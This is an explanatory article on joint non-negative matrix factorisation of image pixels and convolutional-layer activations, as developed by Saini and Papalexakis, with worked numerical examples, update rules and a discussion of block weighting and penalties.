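# Joint factorisation of inputs and layer activations in a trained convolutional network

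## Background: activations, matrix factorisation and the idea of a shared factor

Joint factorisation of inputs and layer activations is an interpretability technique, used to study what a trained image classifier has learned. An analyst passes a set of images through the network, records the numbers that chosen layers produce for each image, and looks for a small number of patterns that account for the pixels and the recorded numbers together. The analyst describes each image with a single list of perhaps 20 weights, and uses that same list to rebuild both the image's pixels and the response of every recorded layer. Uday Singh Saini and Evangelos Papalexakis, of the University of California, Riverside, developed the technique in four papers between 2018 and 2022.

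The networks studied here are convolutional neural networks. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), they dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers took over from 2021. The technique dates from the end of the convolutional period, and some of its assumptions come from how convolutional networks are built.

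### What a convolutional layer outputs

A small colour image is a block of numbers, say 32 pixels high, 32 wide and 3 deep, with one value per pixel for each of red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this block. In an example from Li and colleagues, each filter covers 5 × 5 pixels and all three colours. At every position, the layer multiplies the 75 numbers under the filter by the filter's 75 weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The filter fits at 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions along each side of the image, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of results. Six filters produce six grids, so the layer's output is a block of 28 × 28 × 6 numbers (height × width × channels), with one channel per filter.

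Each of these 4,704 numbers is an activation. Saini and Papalexakis use "neuron" for the place where an activation appears, which is one channel at one position, so the same filter at two positions counts as two neurons.

Most convolutional networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which course notes from Duke University define as max(0, a). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also apply max-pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block (often 2 × 2). The largest of several non-negative numbers is also non-negative, so the result has no negative entries whichever step comes first, as the factorisation described below requires.

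To turn a layer's responses into a matrix, the analyst unrolls the 28 × 28 × 6 block for each image into a column of 4,704 numbers, always in the same order. The N images chosen for the analysis, called the probe set, give N columns. Each column holds the whole layer's response to one image, and each row holds one neuron's responses to all the images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) also flattens activations, but into a separate matrix for each image, with positions along one side and channels along the other. Its groups of neurons explain a single image and have to be recomputed for the next one. Putting many images in one matrix lets the analyst look for what they have in common.

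Unrolling discards the information about which rows belong to neighbouring positions or to the same filter. When an image shifts, a convolutional layer's pattern of activations shifts with it, so a cat on the left and the same cat on the right produce activations in different rows, and nothing built into the factorisation links the two.

The choice of probe set also limits what the factors can show. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a related kind of overview, made from one million randomly chosen training images, and warns that it contains only the activations that occur in the sampled data. The same must hold for a matrix of a few thousand columns. If no image in the probe set contains a bicycle, no factor can show what the network does with bicycles.

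### Approximating a table with a few patterns

A matrix with 4,704 rows and 3,000 columns has about 14 million entries, and nobody can read it directly. Low-rank approximation replaces it with two much smaller matrices whose product comes close to it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a table of everyday things. Suppose a shop records what four people, Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, bought in a month. The columns are the people and the rows are packs of nappies, bottles of milk and bags of flour:

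$$
D=\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0&2\\1&2&3&4\\0&0&3&4\end{pmatrix}\;\approx\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&1\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}=PF
$$

The columns of P are two shopping patterns. The first is two packs of nappies and a bottle of milk, and the second is a bottle of milk and a bag of flour. Each column of F gives the amount of each pattern in one person's shopping. Ben's column, (2, 0), means twice the first pattern and none of the second. Dev's, (1, 3), gives two packs of nappies, four bottles of milk and three bags of flour. Dev actually bought four bags of flour, so the approximation is one bag short.

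A latent factor is a pattern together with its weights for all the people, and d is the number of factors, here 2. The analyst has to choose d, as *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) points out. Factorising a matrix this small saves no space, since it replaces 12 numbers with 14. But for the matrix of 4,704 neurons and 3,000 images, 20 factors need about 154,000 numbers instead of 14 million.

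The usual measure of misfit is the squared Frobenius error, which sums the squared differences over all entries:

$$
\|D-PF\|_F^2=\sum_{i,k}\bigl(D_{ik}-(PF)_{ik}\bigr)^2
$$

In the example the error is 1, because one bag of flour is missing. Raising Dev's weight on the baking pattern from 3 to 3.5 gives 4.5 bottles of milk and 3.5 bags of flour. Two entries are then wrong by a half, but the error drops to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because squaring penalises one miss more than two misses half its size. A fitting algorithm makes many such adjustments to both the patterns and the weights. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed one algorithm for this squared error and another for a different measure. Saini and Papalexakis build on the first.

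### Why forbid negative numbers

The error formula allows negative entries in P and F. The singular value decomposition, the standard tool for low-rank approximation, also allows them, and it reaches the lowest squared error possible for a given d. On the shopping table, its first pattern is a kind of average basket, with every entry positive. Its second pattern has a positive entry for nappies and a negative entry for flour. Adding some of each pattern nearly reproduces Ann's shopping, but the second pattern can't describe a real basket, because no one can buy a negative amount of flour.

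Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in either factor matrix. Paatero and Tapper introduced it in 1994, according to *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009). Because no entry is negative, patterns can only add to one another. If a pattern contains flour, using it for Ann puts flour in her basket, and no other pattern can take it out. The fit therefore favours patterns made of things that occur together, with zeros or small numbers elsewhere. When the columns are images, the patterns are small images, and each picture is a sum of them.

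Lee and Seung argued in 1999 that this makes NMF a way of learning the parts of objects. In their test on photographs of faces, many of the learned patterns looked like noses, mouths and other parts of a face, whereas patterns with mixed signs looked like distorted whole faces. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) states the conclusion strongly, claiming that NMF will "automatically extract localized and meaningful features".

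NMF does not always produce recognisable parts. *A Very Fast Algorithm for Matrix Factorization* (2010) cites work from 2001 that found its additive parts need not be localised. The face photographs were also a favourable case, because Lee and Seung had lined them up by hand so that the nose always fell on roughly the same pixels. The photographs of animals and vehicles that Saini and Papalexakis later use have no such alignment. Non-negativity guarantees that the pieces add up without cancelling, but not that a person would recognise them, which has to be checked case by case.

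The non-negativity constraint at least fits the activations of a ReLU layer, which are never negative. Olah and colleagues report in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that NMF groups represent activations less efficiently than unconstrained groups would, but in their experience seem more independent and more meaningful. They offer no measurement of independence or meaningfulness.

### Two tables about the same people

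Now suppose the local library has a table about the same four people, with picture books in the first row and cookery books in the second:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}3&6&0&3\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&1\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}=OF
$$

The matrix F on the right is the one from the shopping table. Joint (or coupled) factorisation fits both tables at once, with separate patterns P and O for the groceries and the books but a single F that describes each person. The first factor now consists of nappies, milk and picture books. An analyst might guess that it stands for households with small children, but the algorithm finds only that the three items go together across the four columns.

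Two separate factorisations would each return their own patterns in their own order, so the first grocery pattern and the first book pattern might pick out different people. Sharing F ensures that each grocery pattern corresponds to the book pattern in the same position.

A shared description also forces compromises. Suppose Dev buys nappies but borrows no picture books. With the patterns held fixed, the weight on the first factor that best fits his groceries alone is about 0.9. The weight that best fits both his groceries and his loans is about 0.3, which predicts too few nappies and too many picture books. A shared description summarises both tables well when they vary in the same way from person to person, but poorly captures anything that appears in only one of them.

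In the method, the people are images, the groceries are pixels and the library books are neurons, with a further table for each additional layer. The full objective adds up one such squared error for each colour channel and each layer. In the example, nappy purchases and library loans rise and fall together across the same households, but the nappies do not cause the loans. Similarly, a factor that pairs a region of pixels with a group of neurons shows that both are strong in the same images, but not that those neurons detect what is in that region.

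### The question of 2018 and the four papers

In *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Saini and Papalexakis (2018) began by asking how a set of test images interacts with the different layers of a trained network, and whether the network's behaviour on those images can be used to characterise the network.

Earlier methods had given partial answers. Network Dissection, by David Bau and colleagues, measured how well individual units matched a list of concepts, but it needed images in which people had already labelled those concepts. A method by Maithra Raghu and colleagues used correlations to compare hidden layers, but Saini and Papalexakis objected that it did not relate its results to the input data. They proposed putting the raw images and the layer outputs into one low-dimensional space. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they hoped a factor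 would capture a shape common to several digits, such as the round stroke in 0, 6 and 9, and show how each layer responds to it.

They also wanted to do this without labels. The factorisation uses only the images and activations, without the digit labels, although the network itself was trained with them. This would be useful to someone who has a trained classifier and many unlabelled images from a new setting. The analysis also needs no gradients, only the ability to run the network forwards and read its layers.

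The first paper appeared at a workshop of the data-mining conference KDD in London. It describes "very preliminary work" and a model that is "a proof-of-concept", and notes that the model ignores higher-order structure in the images and activations, which tensor methods might capture. Later that year, Saini and Papalexakis followed with a four-page paper at a NeurIPS workshop in Montréal, *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*. It also presents "a proof-of-concept approach", part of an "on-going line of research". Both papers concentrate on the second question and propose that the number of factors needed to approximate the data is related to how well the network was trained.

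By the end of 2020 the emphasis had shifted to the concepts a network has learned, which Saini and Papalexakis (2020) set out to discover in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*. They replaced small digit classifiers as the main example with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They say that they do not comment on the complexity of the learned representations, which had been close to the main subject in 2018. The factorisation still does not use class labels, but they return in the analysis afterwards as a way to name each factor.

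The fourth paper, *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, was written for the 2022 data-science conference DSAA and keeps this aim and most of the same model. Saini and Papalexakis define a concept as a co-cluster, a group of images, pixels and neuron activations that belong together, and add comparisons with established explanation methods. To avoid depending on ReLU, they suggest using semi-NMF for layers that produce negative activations. This variant drops the non-negativity constraint on some of the factor matrices. The patterns in those matrices can then contain negative entries, which weakens the argument from additive parts.

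## The matrices that go in and the objective that joins them

### From one image to three columns

The first network to which Saini and Papalexakis applied the method classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. It has two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 filters of 5 × 5, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. Max-pooling and then ReLU come after each convolution, and the numbers that leave the ReLU are the layer's activations. The analysis covers only the two convolutional layers. One image changes size as follows on its way through them:

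| Step | Size of the result | Numbers per image | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28 × 28 × 1 | 784 | D₀ |
| First convolution | 24 × 24 × 10 | 5,760 | |
| Max-pooling and ReLU | 12 × 12 × 10 | 1,440 | A₀ |
| Second convolution | 8 × 8 × 20 | 1,280 | |
| Max-pooling and ReLU | 4 × 4 × 20 | 320 | A₁ |

These sizes assume that the network uses no padding (a border of zeros around the input) and that max-pooling works on 2 × 2 blocks. The paper gives neither setting, but its plots fit both. A matrix with 320 rows and thousands of columns has 320 singular values, which measure how much each pattern in its singular value decomposition contributes. Saini and Papalexakis plot the "top 25%" of the singular values of A₁, and the axis runs to 80, a quarter of 320. With padding that preserved the size of the grid, A₁ would have had 7 × 7 × 20 = 980 rows, and the axis would have run to 245.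 The neural network library PyTorch also comes with an MNIST example that has the same two convolutional layers. A copy in Debian's source archive uses no padding and 2 × 2 pooling, and passes 320 numbers to the next layer.

Column k of D₀ holds the 784 pixel values of image k, column k of A₀ holds its 1,440 first-layer activations, and column k of A₁ holds its 320 second-layer activations. The joint factorisation relies only on this shared column order to connect the matrices. The row order is arbitrary, since listing the neurons in a different order would only reorder the rows of the pattern matrix in the same way. Saini and Papalexakis built these matrices from a test set of about 6,000 images. Their later paper, *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization* (2018), describes the probe set as a separate hold-out validation set.

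Colour images need one matrix per channel. For the 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR photographs, D₀, D₁ and D₂ hold the red, green and blue values, with 1,024 rows each. Activation matrices are numbered by their order among the layers the analyst chose. Saini and Papalexakis warn that A₁ therefore comes from the second analysed layer, which may be much deeper than the network's second layer.

All these matrices have to be non-negative. Brightness values meet this condition, but many networks receive standardised pixels, some of which are negative because an average has been subtracted. The analyst then has to put the original brightness into D_i. For data with unavoidable negative values, Saini and Papalexakis suggest semi-NMF. *Matrix Integrative Analysis (MIA) of Multiple Genomic Data for Modular Patterns* uses an alternative, replacing a matrix X with two non-negative ones, max(X, 0) and max(−X, 0).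 Applied to a network layer, this would give each neuron two rows, one for its positive outputs and one for its negative outputs.

### The objective

With C colour channels and L analysed layers, the method looks for the non-negative matrices that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$
J=\sum_{i=0}^{C-1}\|D_i-P_iF\|_F^2+\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\|A_j-O_jF\|_F^2,\qquad P_i,\,O_j,\,F\ge 0
$$

For the digit network with d = 10 factors, P₀ is 784 × 10, O₀ is 1,440 × 10, O₁ is 320 × 10 and F is 10 × 6,000. (The 2018 papers store F the other way up, with a row for each image, and write its transpose in the formula. The later papers also add penalties that keep the factors small.)

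The first sum is small when each image's pixels are close to a weighted sum of the pixel patterns in P_i, with weights from that image's column of F. The second sum is small when the same weights, applied to the neuron patterns in O_j, also come close to the activations of each layer. Two images with nearly the same column in F therefore get nearly the same approximate pixels and activations. Saini and Papalexakis hoped to use this to learn whether the same cluster of neurons fires for inputs that are similar but not identical.

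Sharing F is restrictive because a factor with twice the weight in one image as in another must contribute twice as much to the pixels and to every layer. Suppose an early layer responds to anything red, while a later layer responds to tulips but not to fire engines. No single factor can represent both responses exactly, because fitting the early layer requires a large weight for the fire engine and fitting the later layer requires a weight of zero. The factorisation must either use a second factor to represent the difference or leave an error in one of the layers.

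### One large factorisation

Without penalties, the joint factorisation is ordinary NMF applied to a taller matrix. Stack all the data matrices on top of each other, and all the pattern matrices in the same order:

$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}D_0\\ \vdots\\ D_{C-1}\\ A_0\\ \vdots\\ A_{L-1}\end{pmatrix},\qquad
W=\begin{pmatrix}P_0\\ \vdots\\ P_{C-1}\\ O_0\\ \vdots\\ O_{L-1}\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\|X-WF\|_F^2=J
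$$

The squared Frobenius error is a sum over single entries, and each entry of X lies in exactly one block, so the errors of the blocks add up to the total error. W is also non-negative exactly when all its blocks are, so the two problems have the same solutions. For the digit network, an analyst could stack D₀, A₀ and A₁ into a matrix of 2,544 rows, run any standard NMF program, and cut W after rows 784 and 2,224 to obtain P₀, O₀ and O₁. In the example of the shop and the library, stacking means writing the two rows of book loans under the three rows of groceries.

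Genomics researchers use the same construction, which they call joint NMF. *A technical review of multi-omics data integration methods* gives the same sum of squared errors for several kinds of molecular measurement on the same samples. *Imaging genetic association analysis of triple-negative breast cancer* splices the data matrices together and factorises the result to get the shared matrix. *Fusing metabolomics data sets with heterogeneous measurement errors* describes the equivalent for principal component analysis, a relative of NMF that allows negative numbers.

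If each block had its own F, J would split into separate problems, one for each colour channel and each layer. Only the shared F connects them, and sharing it can't improve the fit. With d factors, the joint error is at least as large as the sum of the errors of separate factorisations with d factors each. Extra factors can also remove the connection. For example, three separate factorisations with 10 factors each, one for D₀, one for A₀ and one for A₁, can be rewritten as a joint factorisation with 30 factors and the same total error, in which every factor has non-zero weights in only one block. This factorisation satisfies all the conditions of the model but links no pixel to any neuron. Links become useful to the fit when d is small enough that blocks have to share factors.

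The objective also contains no information about the structure of the network, including the fact that the network computes A₁ from A₀. Swapping A₀ and A₁ leaves J unchanged, and so does moving a row from one to the other, provided its row in the pattern matrix moves too. The filter weights affect J only through the activations they produce. This limits the support for Saini and Papalexakis's claim that their visualisations help to show how patterns in the input "traverse the hidden layers". To find out whether the first-layer neurons in a factor drive its second-layer neurons, the analyst would have to examine the filters or intervene in the network.

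Finally, every factor has a column in every pattern matrix. The column can be all zeros, but the model has no separate factors for patterns that occur in only one block. Lighting variation that affects the pixels but not the activations has to take up one of the d shared factors, distort the others, or remain in the error. *Heterogeneous data integration methods for patient similarity networks*, a survey of methods for medical data, lists this as a weakness of joint NMF, which it describes as sensitive to noise specific to one source. Some later models add factors that only some blocks share.

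### How much each block counts

Because J sums squared errors over all entries, a block with more rows has more influence on F. In the digit network, the pixels supply 31% of the rows, the first layer 57% and the second layer 13%. The imbalance can be much larger in the networks that Saini and Papalexakis studied later. In the version of ResNet-18 written for CIFAR images, the first stage has 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 neurons. The image has 3,072 numbers, so there are about 21 rows of activations for each row of pixels. Each later stage has half as many neurons as the one before, and the fourth has 8,192, which brings the ratio below 3 to 1. Analysing all four stages together would give 40 rows of activations for each row of pixels.

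The scale of a block's values also affects its weight in J, because multiplying a block by 10 multiplies its squared error by 100. Some programs store pixel brightness from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Switching between these scales changes the weight of the pixels in J by a factor of about 65,000, which could easily reverse an imbalance of 21 to 1. Saini and Papalexakis (2018) plot root mean squared errors between roughly 0.1 and 0.4, which are small enough to suggest that they used the scale from 0 to 1.

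In the household example, the scale of one table changes how a person is described. For the Dev who buys nappies but borrows no picture books, the best shared weight on the first factor was about 0.3. If we divide every number in the library table and the book patterns by 3, the tables still contain the same information, but the best weight rises to about 0.7, because a wrong prediction about picture books now adds a ninth as much to the objective.

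When activations dominate to this degree, they almost entirely determine F, and the pixel patterns are whatever images best match the resulting groupings. When pixels dominate, the same formula groups images that look alike, and the neuron patterns show which neurons are active for each group.

It is hard to tell which of these situations applies to the main experiments. Saini and Papalexakis analyse three layers of ResNet-18 over 3,000 images, but they identify the layers only as 0, 1 and 2 in order of depth, and these may not be the network's first three layers. According to the caption of one plot, the last layer shown is the output just before the log-softmax. For CIFAR-100, that means 100 class scores, a tiny block compared with that of a convolutional layer. Class scores can also be negative, and the paper does not explain how they fit into a non-negative factorisation. None of the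 four papers mentions rescaling the blocks, and the sum is unweighted in all four. The code released with the later papers may contain a step that the text omits.

Including the pixels may have had a noticeable effect on the factors. Saini and Papalexakis ran one version with activations only, on a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and probed with CIFAR-100. Its factors include one for oak, maple, willow and palm and another for cattle, elephant, camel and chimpanzee. When they ran a similar analysis with pixels included, several factors mixed unrelated things, such as apple, cockroach and orange, or lion, plate and hamster. These images may share little more than colours and backgrounds. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the table for the activations-only run leaves out 7 of its 20 factors and the two runs may differ in other respects.

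### Ways to balance the blocks

Other fields that analyse several tables together make the weights explicit. *Integrating functional genomics data using maximum likelihood based simultaneous component analysis* includes a weight for each block as part of the general model. In the present notation this gives

$$
J_w=\sum_i w_i\,\|D_i-P_iF\|_F^2+\sum_j v_j\,\|A_j-O_jF\|_F^2
$$

which is the same as multiplying each block by the square root of its weight before stacking. The unweighted objective is the special case in which every weight is 1. That choice treats all entries equally and therefore treats blocks unequally. The need for some adjustment is familiar in genomics: *More Is Better*, a review of data integration methods, notes that joint NMF requires proper normalisation because the input data sets differ in distribution and variability.

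The simplest remedy is to divide each block by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared entries of each block then sum to 1, and the block's term in J is the fraction of that sum that the factors do not reproduce. The analyst must still choose what counts as a block. The digit network has one pixel matrix and two layers, so the layers together get twice the weight of the pixels. A colour image with three separate pixel matrices gets three times the weight of a single layer, unless the analyst first combines the colours.

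Multiple factor analysis divides each block by its largest singular value instead. As *Handling missing rows in multi-omics data integration* describes it, the method runs a principal component analysis on each table, scales the table using the largest eigenvalue, and then runs one analysis on the merged tables. According to *A structured overview of simultaneous component based data integration*, this corrects for both the number of variables and redundancy. Suppose two layers each have a sum of squares of 100. In the first, all neurons rise and fall together, so a single pattern accounts for the full 100. The second has four unrelated patterns of 25 each. Dividing by the norm gives both layers a total of 1. Dividing by the largest singular values, 10 and 5, gives totals of 1 and 4. The strongest pattern then has the same size in both layers, but the more varied layer has more influence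 overall.

Both divisions keep the data non-negative, so either could be used here. But dividing by the first singular value would correct for redundancy less well than it does in multiple factor analysis, where the analyst first subtracts each variable's average. That step can't be used with NMF because it creates negative entries. Without it, the first singular value of a table of activations mostly measures the average level of activity, as the first pattern of the shopping table was a kind of average basket.

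In some experiments, Saini and Papalexakis use a different normalisation, in which every column of every pixel and neuron matrix has length 1. This is harmless in ordinary NMF, because F can absorb the change of scale, but it is a restriction when there are several blocks. The sum of squares that a factor contributes to a block is the squared length of its pattern times the squared length of its row in F. If all the patterns have length 1, a factor contributes the same amount to every block, whether the block has 100 rows or 65,536, so it can't be present in some blocks and absent from others. If the numbers in one block are far larger in total than those in another, no F suits both, so this normalisation makes it more important to rescale the data first.

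### What happens when an object moves

Unrolling discards the spatial relationship between activations, and no choice of weights makes up for this. When an object moves, the same filters respond in different rows. In the second layer of the digit network, neighbouring positions in the 4 × 4 grid are 4 pixels apart in the image, so a digit that moves 4 pixels to the right can shift a filter's response from row 117 of A₁ to row 118.

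A small case shows the cost. Take one channel with four positions, and four images in which the same stroke appears one position further along each time:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The network has detected the same thing four times, but no two columns overlap. The best single factor leaves a squared error of 3 out of 4, and an exact fit takes four factors. If the analyst sums each channel over its positions, the matrix shrinks to the single row (1, 1, 1, 1), and one factor reproduces it exactly.

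The damage is smaller in a real layer because max-pooling absorbs some shifts of a pixel or so, MNIST digits sit near the middle of the frame, and many photographs also centre their subject. With larger shifts, the fit must either use several factors for the same object in different places or spread one blurred factor over many positions. With only 20 factors for 100 classes, there is little room for the first option. The pixel matrices have the same problem. One factor that Saini and Papalexakis label "trees" has its strongest pixel weights in the right half of the image, although trees can just as well appear on the left. But position can also carry information. Their factor for large man-made outdoor things has blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom, which plausibly reflects sky above land. Adding up over positions would erase this arrangement.

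Other methods for finding concepts in networks face the same choice. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty of them. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user defines with examples, also takes in a complete layer. Some of its successors average over positions to save memory, but Schwalbe notes that concept information about a whole image makes it hard to locate the concept within that image. Net2Vec avoids this by examining each position of the activation map separately, with the same weights everywhere. Several factorisations of a single layer also keep channels and positions separate, so the same object in a different position does not count as a new pattern.

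## How the factors are computed and how far they are determined

### The update rules

No formula gives the best P_i, O_j and F in one go. Saini and Papalexakis start from random numbers and improve one matrix at a time, repeating three updates that they adapted from Lee and Seung:

$$
F\leftarrow F*\frac{\sum_i P_i^\top D_i+\sum_j O_j^\top A_j}{\sum_i P_i^\top P_iF+\sum_j O_j^\top O_jF},\qquad
P_i\leftarrow P_i*\frac{D_iF^\top}{P_iFF^\top},\qquad
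O_j\leftarrow O_j*\frac{A_jF^\top}{O_jFF^\top}
$$

The star and the fraction bar work entry by entry, so each entry gets its own multiplier. For the weight of one factor in one image, the numerator measures how much the factor's patterns overlap with the image's actual pixels and activations, and the denominator measures how much they overlap with the current approximation. If the approximation contains too little of these patterns, the multiplier is above 1 and the weight grows. The update for F uses the data from every colour channel and layer, while the update for each P_i or O_j uses only the data for its own channel or layer.

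The multiplier for F comes from the gradient of J. With the stacked matrices X and W from the previous section, the gradient is

$$
\frac{\partial J}{\partial F}=2\,(W^\top WF-W^\top X)
$$

Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this from F, which can push entries below zero. Lee and Seung instead give each entry its own step size, F_rk / 2(WᵀWF)_rk for factor r and image k. The subtraction then turns into a multiplication:

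$$
F_{rk}-\frac{F_{rk}}{2(W^\top WF)_{rk}}\cdot 2\,(W^\top WF-W^\top X)_{rk}=F_{rk}\,\frac{(W^\top X)_{rk}}{(W^\top WF)_{rk}}
$$

The numerator and denominator contain only sums and products of non-negative numbers, so a non-negative entry stays non-negative. An entry that is zero stays zero whatever the data, so the starting values should be positive. Saini and Papalexakis add a small constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero.

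These steps are not small, and a large gradient step can overshoot and raise the error. Lee and Seung proved that this one can't. Take a single image with data column x and current weights f. Its squared error at any other weights g is

$$
E(g)=E(f)+\nabla E(f)^\top(g-f)+(g-f)^\top W^\top W(g-f)
$$

Now replace WᵀW in the last term by a diagonal matrix K with entries (WᵀWf)_r / f_r, and call the result G(g). The new function equals E at the current weights and is nowhere below it, because

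$$
G(g)-E(g)=\tfrac12\sum_{r,s}(W^\top W)_{rs}\,f_rf_s\Bigl(\frac{g_r-f_r}{f_r}-\frac{g_s-f_s}{f_s}\Bigr)^2\ \ge 0
$$

Since K is diagonal, G can be minimised over each weight separately, and its minimum is exactly the multiplicative update. At that point the error is at most G, which is at most G(f) = E(f). The same argument applies to P_i and O_j with the roles reversed. *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) gives the proof in more detail.

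### One step by hand

Take two pixels, two neurons and four images:

$$
D=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&3&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

With one factor and every entry of P, O and F set to 1, the approximation is 1 everywhere. The squared error is 6 for the pixels and 12 for the neurons, 18 in total.

For the first image, the numerator of the F update is 2 + 0 from the pixels plus 1 + 0 from the neurons, or 3. The denominator is 4, because each of the four rows contributes 1, so the weight becomes 0.75. For the third image, the numerator is 0 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, so the weight stays at 1. The new F is (0.75, 0.75, 1, 1), and the error falls from 18 to 17.5.

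Updating the patterns next gives P = (0.96, 0.64) and O = (0.48, 1.92), and the error drops to 13.6. Further rounds bring the error down towards 10 but no lower. The weights of the first two images shrink towards zero, and the single factor ends up describing only the last two images, which have the larger numbers.

Two factors fit both tables exactly:

$$
P=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
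O=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad
F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The first factor links the first pixel with the first neuron in images 1 and 2, and the second links the other pixel with the other neuron in images 3 and 4.

The updates won't reach this solution if both factors start with every entry at 1. Identical factors receive identical multipliers, so they stay identical and can fit the data no better than a single factor could. The error again settles at 10, although an arbitrarily small difference between the factors would let it fall further. Random starting values avoid this problem. The example also shows that Lee and Seung slightly overstated their result when they wrote that repeated updates are guaranteed to reach a locally optimal factorisation. Their proof establishes only the weaker result that the error never rises.

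### Penalties on the size of the factors

In the later papers, Saini and Papalexakis add the squared size of every factor matrix to the objective:

$$
J+\lambda_P\sum_i\|P_i\|_F^2+\lambda_O\sum_j\|O_j\|_F^2+\lambda_F\|F\|_F^2
$$

The penalty λ_F‖F‖² adds 2λ_F F to the gradient with respect to F. Because this term is never negative, the update for F has λ_F F added to its denominator. The updates for P_i and O_j likewise have λ_P P_i and λ_O O_j added to their denominators. In the worked example, λ_F = 1 would change the first result for F to (0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8). The error guarantee still holds, but for the penalised objective, because λ_F‖F‖² equals the squared error on d extra rows of zeros whose patterns are fixed at √λ_F times the identity matrix.

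The purpose is to stop the factors from drifting in scale. Doubling a factor's patterns and halving its weights leaves the approximation unchanged, so J alone doesn't determine their scale. For their main ResNet-18 experiment, Saini and Papalexakis set λ_P = λ_O = 0.0001 and λ_F = 1. These values don't restrain F ten thousand times more than the patterns, even though λ_F is ten thousand times larger than λ_P and λ_O.

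Let p_r be the length of factor r's column in the stacked matrix W, and q_r the length of its row in F. When λ_P = λ_O, the factor adds λ_P p_r² + λ_F q_r² to the objective. Multiplying the patterns by s and dividing the weights by s changes only this penalty, and the best s gives

$$
\min_{s>0}\Bigl(\lambda_P s^2p_r^2+\lambda_F\frac{q_r^2}{s^2}\Bigr)=2\sqrt{\lambda_P\lambda_F}\;p_rq_r
$$

The product p_r q_r measures how strongly the factor contributes to the approximation and doesn't depend on s. Only the effective penalty √(λ_P λ_F) affects which approximation is optimal. For the published values it is 0.01, the same as if all three weights had been 0.01. The ratio of the weights only fixes the scale. At the optimum λ_P p_r² = λ_F q_r², so each row of F is a hundred times shorter than the matching column of W. *Efficient Algorithms for Regularized Nonnegative Scale-invariant Low-rank Approximation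 Models* (Cohen and Leplat, 2024) proves this for a broad family of models and penalties. Because of the square root, cutting λ_F by a factor of 1,000, as Saini and Papalexakis do in a robustness check, weakens the effective penalty only about 32-fold.

A penalty of 0.01 is also very weak. In the two-factor example, it would lower the factors' strengths only from 3.16 to 3.15 and from 4.47 to 4.46. Factors that span thousands of neurons and images are normally far stronger than that, so the penalties in the main experiment probably did little except set the scale.

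The factors may not have finished balancing. In a toy problem with one number in each factor, Cohen and Leplat found that a related algorithm reached the right product quickly but needed thousands of rounds to balance the two numbers. They report similarly slow behaviour on more realistic problems and recommend explicitly rescaling the factors after each round.

### Unit-length columns

In the experiments with unit-length patterns, Saini and Papalexakis drop the penalties on P_i and O_j and divide each column by its length after each update. This fixes the scale, and λ_F then acts on F directly.

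The rescaling changes the approximation, so the error can rise from one round to the next. Each factor must also contribute equally to every block, which raises the squared error in the worked example from 0 to 5. Once both patterns have length 1, the first factor needs a weight of 2 to match the pixels but 1 to match the neurons, so the best single weight is 1.5. For the second factor, the corresponding weights are 1 and 3, and the best single weight is 2.

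### Penalties that keep different images apart

Saini and Papalexakis also propose two models that push fundamentally different images to use different factors, so that a concept doesn't spread over many of them. Both models penalize only F and require each of its rows to sum to 1. The row-sum condition is essential because, as Cohen and Leplat show, a penalty on only one factor matrix has no effect on the attainable error. The fit can shrink that matrix arbitrarily and enlarge the other. Fixing the row sums of F prevents this. *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Structure from Linear and Nonlinear Measurements* (Yang, 2019) adds a penalty on the patterns for the same reason.

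The group-sparse model adds λ_F‖F‖₁,₂. With the groups of images written out as G₁, G₂ and so on, the usual form of this penalty is

$$
\lambda_F\sum_g\sum_{r=1}^{d}\bigl\|F[r,G_g]\bigr\|_2
$$

Penalising squared lengths only shrinks weights, but penalising unsquared lengths can make all of a factor's weights in a group exactly zero. A factor for flowers could then be absent from a group of vehicle images. Saini and Papalexakis recommend this model when the number of groups is known. They don't define the groups or explain how images are assigned to them, and they leave the update steps to the released code. If each whole row of F were one group, the penalty would favour factors spread over all images, contrary to its purpose, because among rows that sum to 1, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) has length 0.5 and (½, ½, 0, 0) has length 0.71. If the groups came from class labels, the factorisation would no longer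 be label-free. In the 2020 paper, Saini and Papalexakis used group sparsity for their activations-only run.

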